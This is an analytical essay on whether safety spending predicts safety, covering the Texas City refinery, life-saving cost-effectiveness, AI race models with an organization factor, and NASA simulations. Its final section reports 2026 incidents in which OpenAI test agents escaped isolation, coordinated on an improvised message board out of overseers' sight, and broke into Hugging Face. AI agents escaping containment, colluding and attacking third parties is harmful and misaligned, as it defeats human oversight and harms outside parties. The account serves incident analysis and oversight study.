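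Feng (2013), in *Effect of safety investments on safety performance of building projects*, tested whether the effect of safety spending depends on a site's safety culture and hazard level. The study used moderated regression, which adds a term that multiplies spending by culture or by hazard. As an invented example, if each extra $10,000 prevents 0.2 + 0.6q accidents, where q runs from 0 for a careless site to 1 for a careful one, the same money prevents four times as many accidents on the careful site. Feng found that basic safety spending (roughly, what the rules and the job require) prevented more accidents where the culture was stronger and the hazard greater. Under some conditions, it might not improve safety at all. Feng concludes that physical protection and safety culture have to work together.

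Feng and colleagues also found that voluntary spending, which goes beyond those requirements, improved safety through safety culture. Money spent on the right things may therefore improve the organization, and a modeller who treats the organization as fixed would miss that benefit. *Mathematical models for determining the minimum level* used the same 47 projects to calculate the voluntary spending that minimized the total cost of prevention and accidents, and found that the amount varied with culture and hazard.

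Forty-seven projects are very few for this kind of analysis. A correlation in a sample that size has to reach about 0.29 to pass the usual statistical test, and interactions between factors are harder to detect than simple effects. The projects had also finished, so people rating the safety culture may already have known how many accidents there had been, which could have influenced their ratings. The same circularity weakens culture ratings elsewhere. The direction of the result is plausible, but the sizes of the effects may not hold in another city, let alone another industry.

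### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower without draining any. The gauge showed a falling level of less than 3 metres when the liquid was actually 48 metres deep. Relief valves opened and sent liquid to a drum from the 1950s, whose stack was open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were in or near work trailers, some of which stood only 37 metres from the drum.

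The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) blames failures at every level of BP, and much of its evidence concerns money. After taking over the refinery in its 1999 merger with Amoco, BP aimed to cut budgets by 25%. The central training department shrank from 28 people to eight. The control room went from two operators to one for the area that included this unit, and in 2003 BP gave that operator a third unit to run. In 2002 engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which would have burned off the vapour safely, but BP chose a cheaper option. According to the Board, a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. A 2002 BP report blamed the plant's condition on a decade of reduced maintenance spending, and BP called for another 25% cut for 2005.

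Other failures would have cost little to fix. Supervisors knew that the level gauge was faulty but signed off equipment checks that nobody had done. Nobody logged a telephone instruction about where to send the liquid. The control screen could have shown the flows into and out of the tower side by side, but nobody had set it up that way. BP also had plenty of warning. A safety plan for 2005 listed the possibility that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months" as a key risk.

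BP replied that its own investigation had not identified budget decisions as a critical factor or immediate cause, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. This conflicts less with the federal probe's account than it seems to, because the immediate cause was a valve that stayed closed during the startup, while the cuts had, over several years, reduced the number of people who might have noticed.

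At the board's urging, BP set up and paid for an independent panel under James Baker, a former American secretary of state. The panel had no mandate to find the cause of the explosion. It found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of BP's American refineries, and described "a number of weak process safety voices" that could not influence the company's strategy. *Process safety* means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, while *personal safety* covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents. BP had ordered the 1999 cut across its refineries, but of these five, only Texas City had a disaster on this scale, so a researcher who counted disasters would have rated the other four as safe.

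### Spending follows danger

Estimates of the effect of spending based on figures like these can easily have the wrong sign, because companies spend more where the work is more dangerous and after something has gone wrong.

Suppose one building site would have 10 accidents without any safety spending, and a more dangerous one would have 40. Each million dollars prevents a fifth of the accidents that remain. The contractor spends $1 million on the safer site and $3 million on the other, which leaves 8 accidents and about 20. An analyst who sees only spending and accidents will conclude that each extra million adds about six accidents, even though the spending reduced accidents at both sites.

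This problem also affects the Singapore research. *The moderated effect of safety investment on safety performance for building projects* (2010) reports that more spending went with better safety once the analysis controlled for hazard. Few industries have a hazard rating that would allow this adjustment.

The Texas City refinery shows how spending can follow accidents. Its maintenance spending rose in 2004, largely because of environmental rules and responses to major accidents and outages. Three workers died there that year. A regression of deaths on spending for the same year would make maintenance appear to cause deaths, and one that treated the extra money as prevention would overstate how careful the refinery had become.

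Rose's use of last year's profit removes only part of this problem. An accident-prone airline could have accidents year after year, and the low profit after each one would then seem to predict the next. Rose found only a slight tendency for airlines that did worse than expected one year to do so again the next, so this probably explains little of her result. Hausman's approach has a different advantage, because the change in owners came from a reform of the whole electricity market, not from an accident at a particular plant.

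### Why injury rates missed the explosion

BP's managers closely watched the injury rate at their Texas City refinery, but it didn't measure the risk of an explosion. According to a blog post, *US Agency Says Cost Cutting, Ignored Warnings Caused BP Explosion* (2006), the refinery's injury rate before the explosion was the lowest in its history and about a third of the industry average. BP said afterwards that a 70% cut in workplace injuries there had led it to believe conditions were improving.

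The company's incentives also favored cost over safety. In 2003 and 2004, cost accounted for 50% of the refinery's bonus scheme and safety for 10%. The only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which doesn't include deaths. The refinery's process safety staff kept their own figures, such as how many relief valves had been tested, but these didn't affect anyone's bonus.

BP also spent money on this kind of safety. In 2004 it greatly expanded a programme in which employees watched each other work and reported unsafe behaviour, and they made 48,000 reports that year. The programme did not typically examine equipment, management or anything else related to process safety. A spending-based model would count the programme's budget as safety effort, just as it would have counted money spent on a flare, which the refinery didn't buy.

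The federal workplace safety regulator made a similar mistake. It concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, so it paid less attention to rarer, catastrophic accidents.

Injuries can fall while the risk of an explosion rises. A hypothetical refinery has 30 injuries a year, 29 from falls, strains and vehicles and one from a leak. A safety campaign prevents 40% of the ordinary injuries, while neglect triples the number of leaks. Total injuries fall by a third, to about 20, but the annual chance of an explosion triples, from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100. The refinery still has a 95% chance of going the next five years without an explosion, and its injury statistics would look good throughout.

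Small events can still give warning of large ones if they share the same causes. Rose combined fatal and non-fatal airline accidents because she thought the same process probably produced both. That is reasonable when a hard landing and a crash can begin with the same pilot error. The Texas City refinery also had warnings of this kind, with more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001. The drum that caused the explosion was known to have released vapour eight times before, and the refinery investigated only three of those releases. Managers would have learned more about the risk of an explosion by counting such releases than by counting minor injuries.

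### What the same money could have bought

Even when safety spending works, a total budget doesn't show how much safety it bought. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) used published estimates to calculate the net cost per year of life saved for 587 American measures, from vaccinations to limits on toxic emissions.

Some measures saved more money than they cost. The most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills, cost $99 billion per year of life saved, according to Heinzerling's *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002). Tengs gave less extreme examples in a 1997 report for the NCPA, an American think tank. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, heart transplants cost $158,000, and controls on radioactive emissions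 from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million. A dollar spent on the screening therefore saved almost 23,000 times as many years of life as a dollar spent on the emission controls.

In follow-up work, Tengs and John Graham, who ran Harvard's centre for risk analysis, used national figures for 185 of the measures to estimate what the country could gain by reallocating the money. They estimated that it was spending $21.4 billion a year on these measures and saving 592,000 years of life. Spending the same sum on the most cost-effective measures first could have saved 1,230,000 years of life and, by their estimate, 60,200 more lives every year. Tengs also found no relationship between a measure's cost-effectiveness and whether anybody had adopted it.

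Heinzerling, a law professor, objected that much of this money was never being spent, so it could not be moved. The government had never put into force 79 of the 90 environmental measures among the 185. Tengs said that the calculation treated only 20 of the 185 as not in use at all, so it must have counted at least 59 of those 79 as at least partly in place. Tengs answered that experts believed some firms were taking such measures anyway. Heinzerling found that implausible, since the measures were expensive and the benefits went mostly to other people.

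Her objection seriously weakens the estimate of 60,200 lives. It matters less for the spread in cost per year of life, because a measure can be poor value whether or not anyone adopts it. But some of the 587 entries are the same measure costed by different analysts, so part of the spread comes from their disagreements. Counting only years of life also leaves out injuries, illness and damage to nature, which makes some environmental rules look worse than they are.

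If a whole safety budget does half as much good as it could, a model based on spending has a fairly small error. In Jones's rule for when to spend on AI safety, halving the effectiveness of spending lowers the product from 3 to 1.5, which is still above the level at which the best budget is zero. If most of the budget goes to one badly chosen measure, the error could be a factor of thousands. A modeller who knows only the total spent can't tell which case applies.

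### Where spending predicts safety

Spending is a good guide to safety when accidents are frequent, people understand their causes, and the money goes towards those causes. Construction comes closest to meeting these conditions, but even there the analyst needs to know how hazardous each project was and how well its managers ran it. Comparing a company with its own past is more reliable than comparing it with other companies, because it removes many of the differences between companies.

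A company's finances predict its safety much less well where a regulator already holds every company to a strict standard, as may be true of the largest airlines. They can also mislead when a company has several kinds of hazard and reports one safety budget for all of them, as BP's behaviour programme shows.

The effect of safety spending is hardest to measure for rare disasters. Rose had roughly 980 accidents in her data, and her main estimate still fell slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. An industry of 100 plants, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster every year, would take almost a thousand years to have that many disasters. Estimates of how much spending lowers the risk of a rare disaster therefore rely on judgement, or on smaller events that share its causes.

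## Choosing a risk function that includes design and organization

On the Singapore building sites, basic safety spending prevented more accidents where the safety culture was stronger. If AI companies are at all similar, a risk function needs a second input besides safety effort, and the modeller has to decide how the two combine. The modeller could multiply them, take the smaller one, or let a cut in one gradually reduce the other. These options can all sound reasonable, but they lead to different risk estimates and policies.

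The race model by Armstrong and colleagues is a good place to compare them because its simplest case has a short solution. The level of precaution is s = µ/(en), capped at 1 (full precaution), where n is the number of teams, e is their enmity and µ is the range of capabilities.

In that model, s is the probability of success, so it already includes any effect of good organization. To separate the two, let s be the share of all possible precautions that a team takes, with each one slowing the team by the same amount as before. Let q, also between 0 and 1, be the contribution of design and organization. The three versions below use invented formulas and values for illustration. They change only how the winner's chance of success depends on s and q.

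### Organization as a multiplier

Suppose that a precaution helps only if people carry it out properly, and that they do so for a fraction q of precautions. Then

probability of success = q × s.

If one team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning still rises by about ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is now worth qse instead of se, so the expected gain is εqse/µ. The expected loss is εq/n instead of ε/n. When the gain equals the loss, q cancels, and s is again µ/(en).

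Badly organized teams therefore race exactly as hard as well-organized ones, because q shrinks the gain and the cost in the same proportion. Only the risk changes, to 1 − qs, which can't fall below 1 − q however careful the teams are.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and q = 0.8. At e = 1, both choose s = 0.5, and the risk is 60%, compared with 50% in the original model. At e = 0.5, both take every precaution, and the risk is 20% instead of zero. A treaty that halved enmity from 1 to 0.5 would therefore not eliminate the danger, as it would in the original model. After that, only a higher q would reduce the risk, because lowering enmity further does nothing. Raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the risk from 60% to 55% at e = 1, and from 20% to 10% at e = 0.5.

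The cancellation depends on every team having the same q, unless e is 1. Suppose e is 0.5, one team's q is 0.4 and its rival's is 0.8. If they take equal precautions, the weaker team values its own victory and its rival's equally, at 0.4s, so it has no reason to hurry. But to act on this, it would have to know how badly organized it was, and the operators and managers in earlier accidents often didn't know this about their own organizations.

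### Organization as a bottleneck

A company that can act on only 80 safety reports a month gains nothing from hiring more people to write reports. In a case like this, the scarcer input decides the result:

probability of success = the smaller of q and s.

When s is below q, the formula and the equilibrium are the same as in the original model. With e = 1, µ = 1 and q = 0.8, two teams choose s = 0.5 and face a 50% risk.

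At e = 0.5, both teams take full precautions in the original model. In this version, any precaution above 0.8 slows a team down without making its AI safer, so each team cuts back to 0.8. A team that cut another 0.01 would gain 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.004, from winning more often but lose 0.005 in safety, so neither goes below 0.8. The risk is 20%, the same as in the multiplier version.

The two versions differ in how much better organization reduces the risk. In the bottleneck version, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 leaves the risk at 50% when enmity is 1, because precaution is the limiting input. When enmity is 0.5, the same improvement cuts the risk from 20% to 10%. A funder who accepts the bottleneck version should therefore reduce enmity before paying for better organization, whereas in the multiplier version either can come first.

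### Haste that wears the organization down

The two versions above treat q as fixed, but the pressure of a race can lower it too. The simplest way to represent this is to let q fall in step with s, so that q = s and

probability of success = s².

A cut of ε now lowers the chance of success by about 2sε, because the team loses both precautions and the ability to carry out the rest. The expected cost is 2sε/n. The expected gain is εs²e/µ, since winning instead of a rival is worth s²e. Setting them equal gives

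s = 2µ/(en),

with a maximum of 1. Teams choose twice as much precaution as in the original model, unless they reach the maximum first.

With µ = 1, e = 1 and five teams, s is 0.4 instead of 0.2, so the teams are more careful. But the chance of success is 0.4², or 16%, so the risk rises from 80% to 84%. With two teams, s reaches 1 and the risk falls from 50% to zero. With four teams, the extra care exactly offsets the squaring, and both models give a risk of 75%.

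A race between two teams is safe in this model, even though haste does extra harm, because the model assumes that every team understands that harm before it makes a cut. Suppose instead that the teams believe success depends on s alone. Two teams settle on s = 0.5, as in the original model, but their actual chance of success is 25%, so the risk is 75% instead of zero. With five teams, the risk is 96%. The crew that dropped one check a year would be a closer match for these teams, because it saw no sign in its record that anything was wrong.

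### Checking for large deviations

The derivation by Armstrong and colleagues and the three above consider only tiny changes in precaution. In principle, a team that gains nothing from a small cut could still gain from a drastic one, and then the supposed equilibrium would not be an equilibrium.

With two teams and µ = 1, a team that cuts its precautions by d below its rival's wins with probability 1 − (1 − d)²/2. One that raises them by d wins with probability (1 − d)²/2. These formulas make it possible to test big jumps:

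- *Multiplier, e = 0.5.* Both teams start at s = 1, with an expected payoff of 0.60 each. Dropping to 0.7 raises a team's chance of winning to 75.5%, but its payoff falls to 0.52.
- *Bottleneck, e = 0.5.* Both start at 0.8, also with a payoff of 0.60. Dropping to 0.5 gives 0.48 and raising precaution to 1 gives 0.53.
- *Haste that wears the organization down, e = 1.* Both start at 1, with a payoff of 0.50. A team that drops to 0.5 wins 87.5% of the time, but its AI then succeeds only a quarter of the time, which gives 0.22.

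A more general argument covers every case in the table below. Winning is worth more to a team than losing only if the team takes enough precaution. Beyond that level, each further step of precaution lowers its chance of winning by a growing percentage and raises the advantage of winning by a shrinking percentage. The payoff therefore rises to a single peak and then falls, and the first-order condition holds at that peak.

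| Probability of success | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (original model) | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| q × s, with q = 0.8 | 60% | 20% | 84% | 68% |
| Smaller of q and s, with q = 0.8 | 50% | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| s² | 0% | 0% | 84% | 36% |

The entries are the risk of disaster with µ = 1. Having fewer teams or less enmity doesn't raise the risk in any row, so the general advice to build trust and merge projects holds under all three changes, but no claim about how much danger would remain afterwards does.

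### Older relatives of these formulas

Economists have studied similar formulas for decades, usually to explain how several people contribute to something they share. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Sometimes the smallest contribution decides the result instead, as when each person looks after one link of a chain, which he called the *weakest-link* rule. Under the opposite, *best-shot* rule, only the largest contribution counts. He showed that people fall short of the ideal amount by less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, and by more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, reported experiments that strongly confirmed these predictions.

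The bottleneck version uses the weakest-link formula, but a single team controls both inputs, so nobody has to wait to see what others contribute. The resemblance to a weakest-link problem is closer between developers. If any one company's careless system could cause a disaster, everyone's safety would depend mainly on the least careful company.

Computer security has the same problem, because one system may depend on many programmers and administrators. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, modeled how much effort each of them would make. When efforts add up, the person who gains most from reliability for each unit of cost does all the work and the others free-ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the person who gains least for each unit of cost sets the level for everybody, because extra effort by the others would not make the system more reliable. Adding people whose costs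 vary therefore makes a system more reliable when efforts add up and less reliable under the weakest-link rule.

The formula also affects which legal rule works. If efforts add up, Varian finds, a court can make the person who could prevent failure most cheaply pay for everyone's losses. The others are fully compensated and so have no reason to make an effort, but the best outcome doesn't require any from them. If reliability depends on the weakest link, everybody has to make an effort, so the court has to set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fall below it. Under Varian's standard, full care by everyone is an equilibrium, but not the only one, because if one person does little, the rest lose nothing by doing little too.

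Real systems rarely depend entirely on their weakest part. In a 1985 correction to his article, Hirshleifer describes a family of formulas that ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Equal weights produce a sum, and putting all the weight on the smallest produces the weakest-link formula. Suppose a developer has s = 0.5 and q = 0.8, and the smaller input has weight 1 and the larger 0.25. After scaling so that a perfect score on both gives 1, the result is (0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8) ÷ 1.25, or 0.56. A modeller who doubts that extra organization is ever useless could use a form like this. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, adds that such "weaker-link" forms have a unique equilibrium, so the modeller doesn't have to choose among several.

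The multiplier version is a small case of a formula in Kremer (1993), *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named after the seals that failed on Challenger. In this formula, a product needs n tasks, and a worker's quality at a task is the percentage of the product's maximum value that survives the worker's mistakes. Expected output is proportional to all these percentages multiplied together. With ten tasks, the product keeps 60% of its value on average if every worker's quality is 95%, and 90% if it is 99%. With fifty tasks, the product keeps only 61% at 99% quality, so a longer chain of tasks needs better workers to achieve the same result.

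Kremer assumes that a company can't replace quality with quantity, just as two mediocre chefs don't add up to a good one. A spending-based model assumes the opposite whenever it lets a safety team's size make up for its lower quality.

In his model, companies whose other workers are skilled gain most from hiring another skilled worker, so they outbid everyone else and the best workers end up together. If safety works the same way, good safety engineers are worth most to developers that are already well organized. Competition for staff would then widen the gap in q between developers. A model with one q for all teams can't show this effect.

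Two features of Kremer's formula need care when the output is safety. A quality of 95% can mean that a worker slightly spoils every product, or ruins one in twenty and leaves the rest perfect. Kremer treats the two alike because his companies care only about the average, but they are very different when the loss is a catastrophe. Kremer also assumes that workers' mistakes are independent. If two tasks must both go right and each fails 10% of the time, independent failures leave an 81% chance of success, while failures that always happen together leave 90%. A shared cause of failure therefore makes a chain of tasks safer than independence would predict, but makes backups, such as Challenger's two O-rings, less safe.

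The best-shot rule fits backups, where Sagan's social shirking is a danger. In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) reaches a similar result with an economic model of free-riding.

### Models in which the past matters

None of these formulas makes risk depend on the system's history, which would require a different kind of model. *Dynamic Modeling of the Trade-off Between Productivity and Safety* (Cowing, Paté-Cornell and Glynn, 2004) presents one for facilities such as nuclear plants and oil platforms, where stopping for maintenance reduces output now but may prevent an accident later.

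Cowing and colleagues use a model with two layers. An engineering risk assessment shows how the condition of each component affects the chance of failure. A *Markov model*, in which the chance of moving to each possible next state depends only on the present state, then tracks the plant through operation, shutdown and possibly an accident. They link the chances to the managers' operating rules and compare the long-run results. They illustrate the method with nuclear plants, including the choice of when to shut down a reactor given the state of its emergency cooling.

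In a much simpler example with invented numbers, a plant runs for eleven months a year and shuts down for one planned month while engineers repair everything. Its emergency cooling has a 5% chance of developing a fault in any month of operation. The chance of an accident is 1 in 100,000 in a month with working cooling and 1 in 1,000 in a month with faulty cooling.

If the managers keep running until the planned outage, the cooling is faulty for an average of 2.4 months a year, and the annual chance of an accident is about 1 in 400. If they stop for a month to repair each fault as soon as it appears, they lose about half a month of output a year and the chance falls to about 1 in 9,500. The two policies could have the same maintenance budget and staff, but they differ in the managers' willingness to stop.

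Stopping is worthwhile only if an accident would be worse for the plant's managers than losing about 17 years of output, so it matters whose losses the model counts. Cowing and colleagues use the managers' values, within limits that regulators set. Harm to the neighbours then matters only as far as the managers care about it or regulators force them to take it into account. Similarly, each team in the race model weighs a disaster only by its own losses.

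*Development of a dynamical systems model of plant programmatic performance* (Hess, Albano and Gaertner, 2005) models the management programmes of nuclear plants in a related way. The analysis supports planning operations and maintenance together and involving people from several disciplines in the decisions.

### Simulating NASA's independent authority

After the loss of Columbia, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology went further and simulated the organization itself. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) uses *system dynamics*, a kind of simulation that tracks how quantities build up and drain away and how feedback loops speed up or slow down those changes.

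Their first model had only a few feedback loops. Successful launches raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more. Budget cuts and complacency reduced safety work, and because accidents usually took years to follow, the cuts seemed harmless and led to more cuts. Risk in the simulation moved in cycles and rose gradually without anyone noticing. The group concluded that NASA should examine safety most closely when a programme seems most successful.

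In a larger model, contracting out more of the shuttle work hardly changed risk until NASA had too little capacity left to oversee its contractors, and then risk rose steeply. A smooth curve fitted to the data from before that point would not have predicted the rise.

NASA then asked for help assessing its new Independent Technical Authority, which gave selected engineers power over safety-related technical decisions and kept their managers and budgets separate from those of the projects. Dulac and colleagues divided their model into nine parts, including the launch rate, the ageing of the shuttles, the skills and number of safety staff, the handling of incidents, and how successful the programme seemed to managers. They tested each part alone before connecting them. For example, with no outside schedule or budget pressure, the part that allocated safety resources should keep them constant.

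The group ran the model 200 times, each time varying the settings that described the new authority at random by up to 30% either way. The runs fell into two groups:

- In more than 75% of them, the authority quickly became effective and credible, and risk stayed low for a long time. Its effectiveness then slowly declined as people came to see safety as a solved problem. A serious incident or accident still happened in the example that the group describes, around month 850, or some seventy years in.
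- In the rest, the authority rose briefly and then collapsed. Once it had too few resources or too little support, its decline fed on itself until accidents became frequent. NASA then put more resources into safety analysis, but the authority had lost so much credibility that it could do little with them. Overwhelmed safety staff issued large numbers of *waivers*, or permissions to fly without meeting a requirement.

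The collapse is the clearest case in any of these models of money that arrives too late to work.

Dulac and colleagues also used the runs to look for early warnings. The number of waivers rose sharply only after risk was already rising fast. The number of incidents under investigation rose sooner, because overworked investigators began to cut corners, which led to more incidents. The group also suggested watching whether the authority could keep recruiting the best engineers, since people inside an organization know which jobs carry prestige. It also found that the authority was not fully independent, because the engineers who did much of its work still had project duties and deadlines.

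A follow-up study, *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007), covered Constellation, NASA's programme to develop new spacecraft for exploration, and drew on interviews with 44 NASA employees. In its simulation, enforcing the schedule very aggressively changed the completion time by less than 2% and did much damage to safety. Giving safety work a higher priority lowered total cost, because good safety advice early in the design reduced rework. Large reserves of time in the schedule made development faster as well as safer. Giving safety staff more power made the system much safer but development slightly slower and costlier.

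The result about schedules challenges the race model's assumption that each precaution a team drops adds a fixed amount of speed. If dropping precautions added only a tenth as much speed, µ would in effect rise from 1 to 10, and up to ten teams would take full precautions even at e = 1. This would help only if the teams knew it, because managers who believe that pressure works will keep applying it.

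But the simulation doesn't measure how much time haste saves. It includes a loop in which schedule pressure exhausts the staff, who then make mistakes that engineers have to correct. Any model in which this loop is strong will show that haste saves little. The interviews support including the loop, but they can't show how strong it is, and the group presents its results as depending on its current assumptions.

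If the loops in the model resemble those at NASA, the 200 runs can show that small differences in how an authority begins may decide whether it lasts. The 75% success rate across the runs does not measure the real authority's chance of success, because it depends on the baseline settings and on the choice to vary them by 30%.

### When one input is enough

A single input works well if safety effort is the bottleneck. In the bottleneck version, the original model is exactly right for two teams at e = 1, since q has no effect there. This is plausible for a developer that has hardly begun to spend on safety and has competent staff who lack only money. One sign of it would be that the last budget increase led to more flaws being found and fixed.

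One input is also enough for studying how teams behave if organization multiplies every team's effort by the same factor, q. In that case q changes the danger but not how hard the teams race, so a study of racing can leave it out. A comparison of policies that don't affect q can leave it out too, as long as nobody relies on the size of the remaining risk.

For most other questions, q belongs in the model, even as a rough range, and it doesn't have to be constant. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that engineers can usually meet the same basic goals with a simpler and less tightly coupled design if they give up some functions or efficiency. A developer could raise q by accepting a less capable system. In a race, this would reduce its lead, as precautions do, so a modeller should account for both losses.

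### What each form needs as data

Suppose that q is 0.8 and that researchers could observe how often developers succeed at different levels of effort. At s = 0.2, the multiplier version predicts success 16% of the time, the bottleneck version 20%, and the version with haste 4%. At s = 0.9, they predict 72%, 80% and 81%. Researchers could tell 4% from 20% by observing a few dozen careless developers, but they would need more than 6,000 trials to tell 80% from 81% among careful ones. Nobody can run such trials with disasters, so the data would have to come from smaller failures with the same causes.

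Each form needs its own kind of comparison, and each has an observation that would count against it.

| Form | What the modeller has to observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| q × s | Developers with similar effort and different organization | Extra effort helps as much at badly run developers as at well-run ones |
| Smaller of q and s | One developer at several levels of effort, some of them high | Results keep improving long after effort passes q |
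| s² | Ratings of the organization before and after a cut in effort | The ratings stay the same after deep cuts |
| Models with memory | Repeated ratings, with the speed of decline and recovery | A neglected organization is as safe as any soon after its budget rises |

The raters must not yet know about any accident. The models with memory need the most data. Dulac and colleagues used interviews, budget figures and personnel figures for their model of NASA's Constellation program, and NASA publishes more about itself than most companies do.

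### How extra parameters can fit anything

Adding q to a model makes it more realistic but also easier to fit to any story. The table of race results contains an example. If we had reliably established an 84% risk for five teams at e = 1, the multiplier version with q = 0.8 would fit that figure exactly, and so would the version in which haste weakens the organization. Because both fit, the figure gives no basis for choosing between them, yet if the five teams merged into two, the multiplier version would put the risk at 60% and the other would put it at zero.

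The exponent in s² is also a choice. If success is s raised to the power k, the same derivation gives s = kµ/(en). For five teams at e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk is 80% when k is 1, 84% when k is 2, 78% when k is 3, 59% when k is 4, and zero when k is 5. A modeller can therefore choose an exponent that gives a frightening or a reassuring result, and describe either choice as a mild assumption about how organizations respond to pressure. If k is 5 and success is also multiplied by a separate factor q, the risk is 1 − q, which can be anything from 0 to 100%.

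A simulation with nine connected parts can be adjusted in far more ways than this. It can reproduce the history of the shuttle programme and still be wrong about what would have happened under another policy. Testing each part separately, as the MIT group did, catches parts that behave absurdly, but several sets of sensible parts may produce the same history.

Modellers can limit the problem by setting as many values as possible before looking at the outcomes they want to explain, then fitting the rest to some organizations and testing the result on others. If they can't measure a new parameter, they should report the result over its whole plausible range. For two teams at e = 0.5, for example, the multiplier version gives a risk of 50% if q is 0.5 and 5% if q is 0.95. Reporting that whole range is more honest than reporting only the 20% in its middle.

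## Examining an AI developer beyond its safety budget

AI companies publish much less about their organizations than NASA does, and most of what they do publish concerns incidents that have already happened.

### What the spending figures show

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, filed publicly for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. The article's breakdown has no line for safety, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

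Even if companies published the share of compute they devote to safety, the shares would be hard to compare. Gan's scenario puts 5% of compute into safety. For Anthropic, 5% of all computing would be about $450 million for the half-year, while 5% of the estimated spending on training, research and internal use would be about $300 million. Two companies with budgets like Anthropic's could therefore both report 5% while one spends 50% more on safety than the other.

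Deciding what counts as safety work is harder still. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers from training models to safeguards, and paused most new product features. Security work can prevent the theft of a dangerous model, but reliability work mostly keeps a paid service running.

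If each of the 150 engineers costs $500,000 a year and spent three months on this work, the bill would be about $19 million, or 0.3% of the estimated spending on research compute. Pausing the features may have cost the company far more in lost sales, which don't appear in a safety budget. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. That delay counts as safety effort in a race model, but it may look like a saving in the company's accounts because the computers could be used for something else in the meantime.

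A team's budget also misses work that crosses departments. Anthropic's public Frontier Safety Roadmap says that many of its safety goals require people in different departments to coordinate.

A company can also pay for a safeguard that doesn't run. Anthropic has automatic filters, called classifiers, that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations. A safety budget would still include the full cost of building them.

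### Systems safety comes to AI

Researchers had already brought systems-safety ideas into the AI debate. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, drew on work on high-reliability organizations, and Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, drew on Perrow's normal accidents. Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* drew on the engineering tradition Leveson belongs to. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for the claim in the title.

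If they are right, an AI model is like the valve on the test bench, and nobody can tell whether it is safe without examining the people, rules and software around it. Two sets of incidents in 2026 can be used to test this idea, because the companies published accounts of what their staff knew and did. In both, the developers were testing AI *agents*, models that carry out long tasks by using software tools.

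### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

On 26 August, the same day OpenAI published a technical report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days' work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised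 message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Several conditions contributed. The agents shared an internal service that supplied them with software and had previously unknown flaws. OpenAI let some agents work on a problem for much longer than its products allow, and those agents were more likely to join the board. Some of the problems may also have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

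People at OpenAI had several chances to notice. The table follows the company's report.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Agents still had a route to the internet in June |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the test and to the message board | The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
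| 5 July | After the shared service crashed, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it | They took it offline and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert led back to the same test | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

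Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes this record as a failure to notice and act on warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

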